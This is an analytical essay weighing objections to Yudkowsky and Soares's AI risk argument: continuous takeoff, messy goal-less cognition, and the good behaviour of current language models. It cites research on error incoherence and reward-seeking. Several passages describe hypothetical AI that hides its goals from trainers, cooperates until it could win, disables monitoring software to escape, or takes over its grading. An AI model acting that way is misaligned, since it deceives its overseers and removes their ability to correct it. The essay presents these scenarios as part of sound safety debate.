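In the rocket dialogue on MIRI's website, Alfonso never argues that rockets will improve gradually. He doubts that airplanes will rise even as high as weather balloons within the next century. Besides the pilot who steers back on course, he has a rough idea of how design problems could be fixed, since he would expect safety researchers to test their fin designs with today's airplane engineers. He gives no reason to think that a method that works on airplanes will work in space, or that a short flight will reveal what would go wrong on a long one.

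Beth worries that steering fins may stop working at great heights, which directly denies the repair premise. Alfonso has hardly begun to make the argument she is answering, and the grade is again "weakened." Trapaucius states the growth premise but leaves out the two that make it reassuring. Alfonso leaves out the growth premise as well, and only hints at repair.

### The gap and the dragons

The best reply to the objection is Yudkowsky and Soares's gap between "before," when an AI could not yet win, and "after," when it could. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp distinction, unless AI goes instantly from helpless to all-powerful. They see a continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity. They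 argue that AI systems will enter the same middle region, where people will observe problems and correct them.

Continuous progress can still cross a threshold. However slowly an AI's power grows, there may be a first moment at which it would win if it tried, and every test before then would be of a system that would have lost. The Chicago reactor supports both sides. It became critical at a definite point, although its builders added material one layer at a time. But they also measured the neutrons as they built, and they had a theory that told them what to measure and how to extrapolate, so they knew in advance roughly which layer would make the reactor critical. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI could overpower its makers, so gradual growth helps AI developers less than it helped the physicists.

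Microsoft also differs from an AI in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. Microsoft can fight regulators openly because when it loses, it usually pays a fine and carries on. Developers would probably retrain or delete an AI that resisted them and lost. An AI that understood this would have a reason to cooperate until it could win, so people might learn much less from watching it than from watching a company. Microsoft also acts through a great many employees, any of whom can refuse an order or call a reporter.

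Barnett and colleagues' other example is a program of genetic engineering that makes people smarter over many generations. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but only after many intermediate stages, which would give others time to notice problems and adjust. The warning premise is plausible here because slightly enhanced people would probably resemble greatly enhanced ones in most of the ways that matter, and because a human generation lasts about 25 years. AI companies, by contrast, release new models every few months.

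In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares address slow progress with an analogy to somebody who tries to enslave unfriendly dragons. They argue that it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether they would be easier to make safe if they grew more slowly.

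This reply is weak, because an analogy can show the logic of a situation without being about anything real. This one shows that extra years of childhood don't help if nothing changes how the dragons feel about their owners. A better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the dragons stay unfriendly as they grow. Critics who accept the repair premise think people could change the dragons while they were small, and the analogy gives them no reason to doubt it.

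Barnett and colleagues' second and much better reply is that developers have in fact made AI safer this way. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's language models became far more controllable and more compliant with instructions. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, observing problems and patching them over successive versions, without finding a general solution to alignment.

This is real evidence for the repair premise, since some of the repairs have survived several large increases in ability. But the good behavior of current models comes from systems on the near side of the gap, none of which could have defeated the people correcting them.

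The continuity objection seems to weaken premise 4 without refuting it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to think that repairs might fail at the gap, since a sufficiently capable AI could have a motive to hide its faults, but they haven't shown that repairs will fail. Their critics can point to about seven years of successful patching, though on systems too weak to provide the hardest test.

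### Progress up to late 2026

The growth premise is the easiest of the three to compare with data. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the group's figures, the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 it went above that trend, so a straight-line forecast from the earlier scores would have been somewhat too low.

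Progress on individual tests has looked quite different. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, the best models had scored over 70% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures.

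These two patterns are compatible, because steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement on the whole task. Suppose a model passes a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it will pass about 0.6% of such tasks. If its success rate per step climbs steadily to 97%, it will pass about 74%. An index that combines many tests will usually look smoother than any one of them, because the sudden improvements come at different times.

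This supports Christiano's view of AI progress in general, but it makes that view less reliable as a source of warning. Escaping from a company's control also takes many steps, and an AI would probably have to get nearly all of them right. An AI could therefore go from hopeless at escaping to rather good at it over a period of months while the index rose at its usual rate. Developers could get some warning by testing the individual steps, if they knew what the steps were and the AI did its best on the tests.

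World output hasn't yet doubled within four years, let alone within one, so Christiano's test of takeoff speed remains unresolved. The lack of a doubling would do little to reassure Yudkowsky, who told Christiano that he mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

### How much time smooth growth leaves

Even a takeoff that Christiano would call slow can look abrupt to people living through it. A reply to an online post titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Human output stays at 100 units, and AI output starts at a little over 1 unit. Total output then grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. It almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human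 output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet at the end of the first year growth would look normal in the economic statistics, and four years later AI would be producing three times as much as all human workers.

A report from Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, the report's author estimated about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years and about a 10% chance that it would last less than three months, but warned that these numbers weren't robust.

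Developers need to know how many rounds of repair they can fit in. Suppose a dangerous fault first becomes visible when AI reaches one score on a capability index, and developers lose the ability to correct it at some higher score. The time available is the gap between the two scores divided by the yearly rate of growth. Suppose also that each round of repair, in which developers notice a problem, find its cause, retrain the model and test it again, takes three months. In the table below, the growth rate of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI's trend, and every other number is invented for illustration.

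| Distance between the scores | Growth per year | Time available | Rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 14 points | 2 years | 8 |
| 14 points | 14 points | 1 year | 4 |
| 7 points | 14 points | 6 months | 2 |
| 7 points | 28 points | 3 months | 1 |

Growth is perfectly smooth in every row, yet developers get eight rounds of repair in the first case and only one in the last. The last case might happen if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research and doubled the pace. Nobody knows the true distance between the scores, and assuming smooth growth doesn't help to estimate it.

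The value of each round depends on whether the repairs last. If they do, and every round removes half of the remaining fault, eight rounds leave about 0.4% of the original fault and two rounds leave 25%. If the repairs stop working whenever the AI becomes more capable, the developers with two years are hardly better off than the developers with three months.

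## The objection that AI cognition is messy and not goal-seeking

Repairs are most likely to fail on an AI that has a goal of its own, because it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Yudkowsky assumes in the first half of premise 3 that a sufficiently capable system will have such a goal. He expects it to use consequentialist cognition, as a chess program does on a small scale when it estimates how likely each available move is to lead to a win and plays the best one. He expects a powerful AI to choose its actions in the whole world this way, and to keep the same goal over time.

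Many critics think a trained neural network is more like a jumble of habits and partial drives than a single-minded planner. Even if they are right, the jumble could still be dangerous. Their view is reassuring only if the jumble persists as AI becomes more capable and is safer than a single-minded planner would be.

### The coherence argument

One long-standing reason to expect goal-seeking AI comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers osmium to gold, iridium to osmium, and gold to iridium, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. A trader can offer it osmium for its gold, then iridium for the osmium, then gold for the iridium. The agent ends up with its original gold and three cents less, and the trader can start again. It would have done better to keep the gold. Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated, which Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply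 goal-directed behavior* as meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 2.

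Applied to AI, the argument is that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a capable AI, or the company that builds it, will tend to remove the inconsistencies. The AI will then act as if it were maximizing some utility function. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if somebody switches the agent off, so the AI will seek power and resist shutdown.

Shah objects that requiring an agent to act as if it were maximizing something doesn't restrict its behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. For example, a chess program that picks its moves at random plays terribly, but it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact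 game it played and 0 to all others.

The trades made by the agent with the gold can be explained the same way. Perhaps it enjoys swapping metals and thinks three swaps are well worth three cents. We therefore can't use the coherence argument to predict behavior until we specify what kinds of things the agent cares about. If it cares only about how much metal and money it ends up with, it should avoid the trader, but it need not if it cares about how it spends its time.

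*comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Both objections may well hold for an AI that already cares somewhat about outcomes. Waste leaves such an AI with less of what it wants, so reducing waste should make it better at pursuing its goals. But critics of premise 3 doubt that the AI will care about outcomes at all, and no theorem about consistency can settle that. A better reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes is that developers now often train AI on them, such as whether its code passes a set of tests.

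In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah agrees emphatically that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will end up building AI that makes such plans. So he doesn't claim that AI will stay messy. He expects it to develop this reasoning gradually, as its rules of thumb become less shallow, and thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. He also thinks such reasoning is frightening only if it aims at a bad goal, and that it might well aim at a good enough one without much effort. Shah therefore removes one argument for premise 3 but accepts much of the premise.

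### Ngo's theorem prover and shard theory

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans do but are significantly less "agentic." He meant roughly that they would be less inclined to pursue goals, though he admitted that the word needed a better definition.

Ngo's main example was an AI trained only on proving mathematical theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. His intuition was that such an AI could go far beyond human level without acquiring any goals about the real world. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

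Ngo also thought humans were a misleading precedent. Human ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving math problems. He suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, though he agreed when pressed that this wasn't the only reason. Evolution did very little to optimize human brains for science. He argued that an AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

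Yudkowsky conceded that his model of intelligence didn't rule out a shallow mind that could prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorizing a great many patterns of proof. That is more than a reader of his dialogues might expect him to concede. But he saw little overlap between proving the conjecture this way and helping people solve alignment, which is what Ngo wanted such systems to do.

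In a later exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, Ngo asked whether consequentialism was a well-defined concept. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, and worried that outside very special cases it might be only an evocative metaphor. This worry is reasonable. The definition is clear for a chess program, which has a list of legal moves and a rule for winning, but there is no agreed way to inspect a large neural network and measure how much of this kind of reasoning it does.

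Ngo mostly argued that training might not produce certain goals. Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, developed shard theory to explain what training does produce. When an action earns a reward, training strengthens whatever inside the network produced that action in that kind of situation. After many rewards, the system has many separate drives, or shards, each active only in certain contexts. A child who has often enjoyed juice will reach for a glass on the table without planning to maximize the amount of juice in the universe. If AI works this way, it may never acquire one overriding goal, and some of its drives could be kind. Pope also relies heavily on how current models behave.

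Both views allow that AI could become less messy. Ngo accepted for the sake of argument that some level of intelligence requires what Yudkowsky calls deep problem-solving patterns, but he thought AIs at a wide range of levels below that could help with alignment. A shard theorist can also accept that one drive might eventually dominate the others.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that as things become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe in terms of a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory.

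His evidence was a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in an appendix. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them what he was testing. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent. The same trend appeared separately among living creatures, AI models and institutions.

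The survey is suggestive, but it may have measured something else. It asked how well one could explain an entity's behavior as optimizing a single fixed utility function. As Shah pointed out, one can strictly speaking always do this perfectly, so the raters must have been judging how easily they could think of a simple goal. That is easier for a beetle than for a university, partly because a university does more things, which doesn't necessarily mean it undermines itself.

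### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein is also one of the people behind the 2026 study, which replaces opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same task many times and asked how much of their error was consistent. They used a standard identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so a score of 0% means the model always goes wrong in the same way.

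To illustrate the formula from their coding experiments, suppose an AI writes a program ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a single test and 0 if it fails. If nine attempts pass, the average is 0.9. The error is 0.1, because one attempt in ten missed the target by 1. The average is 0.1 below the target, so the bias is 0.1 and bias² is 0.01. The nine passes each differ from the average by 0.1 and the failure differs by 0.9, so the variance is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

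| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice tests, each model answered three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

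The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. When they split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Another model family, Llama 3, didn't show that trend on the test of general knowledge.

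In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which direction to go sooner than they learned to keep going that way reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue that the mess might last because it is very hard to make a complicated system optimize for one fixed thing, and this may get harder as the system becomes more capable. Small random errors also accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

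This is the best evidence for the objection, but the measure has a serious limitation. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, as the table shows. Suppose the test is whether an AI leaves its monitoring software alone, and in one run out of ten it disables the software as part of a careful plan to escape. It would score 90% for incoherence because its behavior is inconsistent between runs, even though it might need only one run to escape.

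The researchers point out another limitation. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they worry that it would cause most of the remaining error as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink toward zero. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a wrong training target to be one of the ways AI goes wrong.

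### The mess in the dialogues

Early in the second debate in *On Fleshling Safety*, Klurl asks whether Trapaucius learned anything about what the humans want. Trapaucius says not much, since he hadn't thought it important, and that at a glance he saw nothing "coherent enough to be called a utility function." He could have argued that creatures with such muddled motives are unlikely to organize an attack on a visiting spaceship, but he changes the subject to whether humans can suffer. He soon predicts that they will give him half their rare metals out of gratitude.

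For the rest of the journey he argues almost the opposite. He insists that humans have one simple disposition, korrigibility, and that their disobedience is only error, all of it variance in the terms of the 2026 study.

Klurl is the one who believes in messy minds. He says evolved programs are often patchworks whose parts work half against each other, because natural selection can't simplify a design as a whole. He suggests that human children listen to their parents out of some mixture of "love," "imitation" and "respect," each of which could evolve separately. This is very close to shard theory, but Klurl treats it as a reason for fear, because drives that produce obedience at home may produce quite different behavior when a stranger lands in a spaceship and demands iridium.

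Klurl's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects obedience, but it is a weaker reason to expect an attack, since a jumble of drives doesn't reliably produce that either. Trapaucius misses his best chance to say so after they reach Earth, when Klurl discovers that humans have thousands of nuclear weapons and reports that most of them are for hitting other places on the same planet. A skeptic who believed in messy minds would have pointed out that the humans have become vastly more powerful and are still working against each other. Trapaucius only observes that the missiles can't threaten his ship.

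Nobody in Yudkowsky's story argues that minds could stay messy as they grow more capable. The ending even treats lasting messiness as a mystery. Klurl and Trapaucius get drunk, quarrel and let a captive fool them, and some of the humans notice that real superintelligences shouldn't be like this. The machines stay muddled only because Something long ago put hidden machinery into every machine mind to stop it from becoming a true superintelligence.

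The grade is "mentioned," though a stricter reader could choose "absent," because Trapaucius states the observation but not the conclusion. Ngo, Pope, Turner and Sohl-Dickstein had all made their arguments by 2023, two years before the story, so the date rule doesn't excuse the omission.

In the rocket dialogue, Alfonso appeals to wind and weather, which make the world complicated but have nothing to do with how a mind works, and a rocket has no motives that could be muddled. Every version of the objection discussed here appeared after that dialogue, Shah's essay by only a couple of months, so the fairest grade is probably "not yet available," although people had doubted long before 2018 that minds have single goals. The objection was available by the time of *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, so the grade for that dialogue is "absent." In it, Bernie Bankman is either honest or running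 a deliberate fraud, and nobody suggests that he might be too disorganized to have a plan.

### Whether the mess would last

Ngo and Yudkowsky's central question was whether intelligence can be separated from goal-seeking. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems requires the dangerous kind of thinking. He argued that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. Similarly, he thought, whatever lets a mind prove deep theorems would also help it make tools and manipulate people.

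Ngo asked what exactly the abilities have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining this to anyone. He instead claimed that people who don't know about the shared part will overestimate how separate the abilities are. That could be true, but it gives a doubter little to examine.

In plainer terms, the argument is that an AI carrying out a year-long project has to foresee obstacles and find ways around them, or the project will fail. If incoherence keeps an AI from carrying out a long and dangerous plan, it also keeps the AI from finishing the long, useful projects that customers pay for. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train it away, and they are trying to.

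Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them left about 3% of it. They add that this is impractical for actions in the real world, which an AI usually can't undo and retry.

This argument still doesn't establish all of premise 3. An AI could plan very well until it finished a task, then start the next one without carrying over any goals. Ngo also suggested an AI that only states plans and leaves people to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky replies, in Shah and Yudkowsky, that this is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough for people to save the world with them, and that an AI with weaker plans would be about as useful as a rock. Shah, who is more hopeful, thinks a plan could cause extinction only if it were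 too complicated for the people executing it to notice where it was leading, and that producing such a plan might require much more intelligence.

A mind can also be dangerous while remaining messy. Humans have conflicting, context-bound drives, yet they have exterminated other species and built nuclear weapons, partly by forming organizations in which people check each other's mistakes. Many copies of a messy AI might do the same, though such checking works best on errors that differ from member to member, and a group may well keep any bias that all its members share. The human example is strong evidence that messy minds can do harm. It is weaker evidence that they would cause extinction, because people's conflicting drives include affection and guilt, and have so far stopped them from using most of their worst weapons.

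The most recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers let an AI attempt tasks and strengthen whatever earned a high score. Turner has argued that this makes a system good at getting reward without making it want reward. But an AI might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, which researchers call reward-seeking. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), there is reason to expect this because keeping track of the grader reliably earns high scores under almost any scoring rule. The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run without safety training. If their reasoning was right, later versions should be more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader. The paper cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that o3 reasoned more about its grader as this run went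 on.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training should favor reward-seeking, the strategy of pleasing the grader. Suppose an AI earns 10,000 rewards, spread evenly over the kinds of task in its training. A habit that works on only one kind of task can be strengthened 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking could be strengthened all 10,000 times in either case. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win however rare it was at the start. This leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, though it comes from the model and not from measurements of real systems.

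If the hypothesis is right, narrow training should produce the context-bound drives that shard theory describes, and developers are moving away from narrow training as they train on ever more kinds of task. This is a better reason than any Klurl gives to doubt that AI cognition will stay messy. It only partly vindicates Yudkowsky, because a reward-seeker may seek only a high score on its current task, and its developers still decide what earns one. They would lose that control if the AI became able to take over the grading.

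## The objection from the behaviour of current language models

Today's language models mostly do what people ask, whatever aims they may have. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use them every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and that people rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. If training ordinarily produces systems with the wrong aims, as premise 2 implies, it is strange that the models appear to behave so well.

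The objection is roughly that training has taught language models to follow instructions and to judge fairly well what people would call good or bad, and that they behave well because training gave them aims close to the ones their developers intended. Developers will train more capable systems in similar ways, so on this view they should be able to steer the aims of those systems too. Both sides mostly agree about how current models behave, but they disagree about whether that behavior comes from good aims and whether methods that work on current models will work on much more capable ones.

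### Evolution and gradient descent

The analogy with evolution that Yudkowsky uses to support premise 2 has a second standard example besides ice cream. Humans passed on their genes quite well for most of prehistory, but birth rates collapsed after they invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) repeat the example in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online appendix. They use it to explain how an AI could look harmless in ordinary conditions and act quite differently once it had more options. Even people who want children don't care about genetic fitness as such, they add in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*

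Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5% in 2023, thinks the analogy tells us roughly nothing about AI. Natural selection could change only the genome, which sets up a person's brain and the way it learns. Each person then has to acquire values from experience. Gradient descent changes what the network has learned directly. Pope's comparison of the two has three levels:

| Level | In people | In AI systems | What shapes it |
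|---|---|---|---|
| Setup of the learning process | Genome | Training code | Natural selection; programmers |
| What the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the numbers inside the network | Experience; gradient descent |
| Use of that learning in the moment | Activity of brain cells | Activations | The current situation |

A modern person who uses birth control is a new learner who grew up with different experiences, not a prehistoric person who has moved to a city. Pope argues that we can learn little about how one trained AI will behave in a new situation by comparing two learners with different upbringings, and that the comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is. Prehistoric humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made them value it, whereas a language model is exposed to descriptions of human values throughout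 its training.

He treats the ice cream example the same way. When people eat ice cream, inborn reward circuits fire and make them more inclined to seek it out. He thinks the lesson for AI is that developers shouldn't reward systems for doing bad things. He doesn't claim this is easy, because developers often use trained reward functions rather than written ones, and they don't know exactly what the trained ones reward.

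Barnett and colleagues draw the same contrast. They add that the genome holds very little information compared with a brain, so natural selection can influence motives only coarsely. They think gradient descent is much closer to the learning inside a brain, and that such learning has predictable results. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too.

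This is a good criticism of the analogy, and it removes one of the main supports for premise 2. But the premise could be true without the analogy, because many different aims would fit the same behavior. Human learning also includes cases of outward compliance. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Republican whose employer sends him on a diversity course. He understands the material and passes the test, but his beliefs don't change, even though the course acted on his brain rather than his genome.

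But the employee already had his opinions when the course began. So a lot depends on what an AI already wants when its developers start training it to be good. The essay supposes that by then it has a complicated set of goals about completing tasks. If it has no such goals yet, there may be nothing for good behavior to hide.

Pope also thinks that training a network on an objective almost never makes it want that objective, which is in some tension with Barnett and colleagues' claim that developers get what they train for. GPT models predict text, but they don't seem to want text to be predictable. When users tell them that they can influence their own future training data, they don't simply choose the texts that are easiest to predict. This counts against Yudkowsky's guess that an AI trained to predict humans might come to like easily predicted imitation humans. But it also gives developers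 less reason to hope that training a model to be honest will make it care about honesty.

### GPT-4 and the genie

Older arguments about AI risk often featured a servant that took its orders too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

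Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished the problem of producing a usable statement of what people value, which MIRI called value specification, from the problem of making an AI care about it. GPT-4 generally did what its users meant, and it judged which outcomes were good or bad almost as well as an average person. Developers could therefore ask such a model to score outcomes instead of writing human values out in code. Barnett concluded that value specification was easier than MIRI had suggested, but said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

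Yudkowsky wrote in the replies to Barnett's essay that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes the second task harder. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

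Another participant compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever picks up. The participant's point was that a short program could do either without solving any part of alignment. Someone else thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI itself, where it would share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning.

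Barnett seems to be right that specification turned out easier than many people expected, and Yudkowsky is right that getting an AI to care is the harder problem. But progress on specification probably helps with caring. It is easier to train an AI to pursue something if it already has a good concept of it, just as it is easier to send somebody for a wrench if they know what a wrench is. One participant objected that the concepts developers most need, such as corrigibility, aren't part of everyday human life and so aren't in the training data. Another replied that people write about these concepts too, and that corrigibility elaborates on the idea of continuing to do what certain people tell you.

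Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any of them. The question is fair to ask of both sides, because nobody can yet look inside a large network and reliably tell what preferences it has, if any. They can only argue about which explanation of its behavior is more probable.

### The AI-permitting faction

The rocket dialogue and *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* both came out before ChatGPT, so the grade for each is "not yet available."

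Yudkowsky did include a version of the objection in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. In the third part of that dialogue, the Listener asks for a simpler example than Bernie Bankman's investment scheme. The Epistemologist offers the future of AI, a subject on which, he says with heavy irony, everyone on Earth agrees. He imagines a faction that wants to lift a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Its members argue that current models are nice to users and haven't wiped out humanity, so future models will be nice too. The Listener says that nobody would be convinced by that, and describes five stages through which AI systems might pass:

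1. The models aren't smart enough to consider wiping anyone out. There is probably little behind their good behavior to contradict it.
2. The models talk openly about foolish plans to destroy humanity, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, did in 2023. Companies train them to stop saying such things.
3. The models have more coherent goals. Training can still stop them from having goals that they would blurt out, or at least from talking about them, much as parents might with a seven-year-old.
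4. The models know what their trainers want to see, and they show it. Training can't remove their goals because they never reveal them.
5. The models calculate that they would win, and they kill everyone.

This is a good answer to somebody who merely extends a trend, because an observer who sees only polite conversations can't tell the fourth stage from success. But the account depends heavily on whether training in the third stage removes the bad goals or only the talk about them. The Listener is right to worry if it removes only the talk, but if it removes the goals, the models have none to hide in the fourth stage. A real critic would press this point, and nobody in the dialogue does.

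The faction has no speaker, so the Epistemologist reports what its members would say, which amounts to arguing that no superintelligence will destroy us because none has so far. He replies that such disputes call for an argument about how the world probably works. Pope and Barnett had offered such arguments in 2023, and Yudkowsky had replied to Barnett about five months before the dialogue appeared. The dialogue omits their reasons for expecting good behavior to continue, so the objection's grade is "weakened." The faction never mentions that gradient descent acts directly on what a network has learned, or that language models acquire human concepts from human writing.

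### Trapaucius and the obedient children

Trapaucius also relies on observed good behavior. He saw human children obeying their parents, and he reasons that if humans are korrigible to their parents, they must owe the greatest obedience to him, their ultimate ancestor.

Trapaucius comes closest to the real objection when he argues that natural selection must favor obedience, because a child who ignores its parents may walk off a cliff. This argument at least connects the behavior to the process that produced it. But nothing in human evolution rewarded anyone for obeying Trapaucius or handing over iridium. Developers, by contrast, train language models directly to follow people's instructions, after the models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

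The dialogue would match the real case only if Trapaucius had raised the humans himself on the machines' literature and corrected them whenever they disobeyed him. He would also have to have given them millions of unfamiliar tasks, most of which they carried out as he intended. Klurl could still have objected, but not on the grounds that humans had never met a machine.

One reader made much the same complaint in the comments on the story. Trapaucius calls korrigibility the simplest and most natural way for any mind to think, but the optimists this reader had in mind don't say that. They think that during pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text, it learns what it means to follow an instruction, and that Anthropic's later training directs it toward that concept. They also think the concept is natural, in that many different learners would arrive at it, and that it will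 carry over to new situations well enough for their purposes. They hope that models with this property can help humanity through the arrival of much more powerful AI.

The reader improved on one of Trapaucius's analogies. Trapaucius protests that by Klurl's reasoning the planets might be obeying a million laws other than gravity and should fly off into space. Klurl answers that planets follow an exact law very precisely. The reader replied that physicists replaced Newton's law with a better one, yet Newton's was good enough to land people on the Moon, so a rough understanding of what a model is doing might also be good enough. The reader allowed that this hope could be delusional, but didn't think the story had explained why.

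*On Fleshling Safety* also gets the grade "weakened." Trapaucius cites the good behavior and makes a crude version of the claim that training favors it. He omits two premises that had been in print for two years: that people choose the training target and train on it directly, and that the learner already has the relevant concept. Davis's Simplicia makes a much fuller case.

### Klurl's filters

Klurl might still have an answer to the better version. He doesn't claim that human minds are random. He says that natural selection passes possible minds through a series of filters, and that Trapaucius has to show that almost nothing except korrigibility gets through. Suppose natural selection favors korrigibility by a factor of *k* over each of *n* equally plausible rivals. Then:

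P(korrigibility) = k / (k + n)

If *k* is 10 and there are 1,000 rivals, the probability of korrigibility is about 1%. If *k* is a trillion and there are ten rivals, korrigibility is practically certain. Klurl offers both cases and asks which one resembles human evolution.

This is a fair way to set up the problem, and it also applies to language models, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Pope gives reasons to think that *n* is smaller for AI than Yudkowsky supposes. Yudkowsky pictures the possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny region. Pope replies that practical training methods reach only a small part of that sphere. Both brains and language models learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement, and the models learn from human text. He also points out that different networks with similar training tend to develop similar internal representations.

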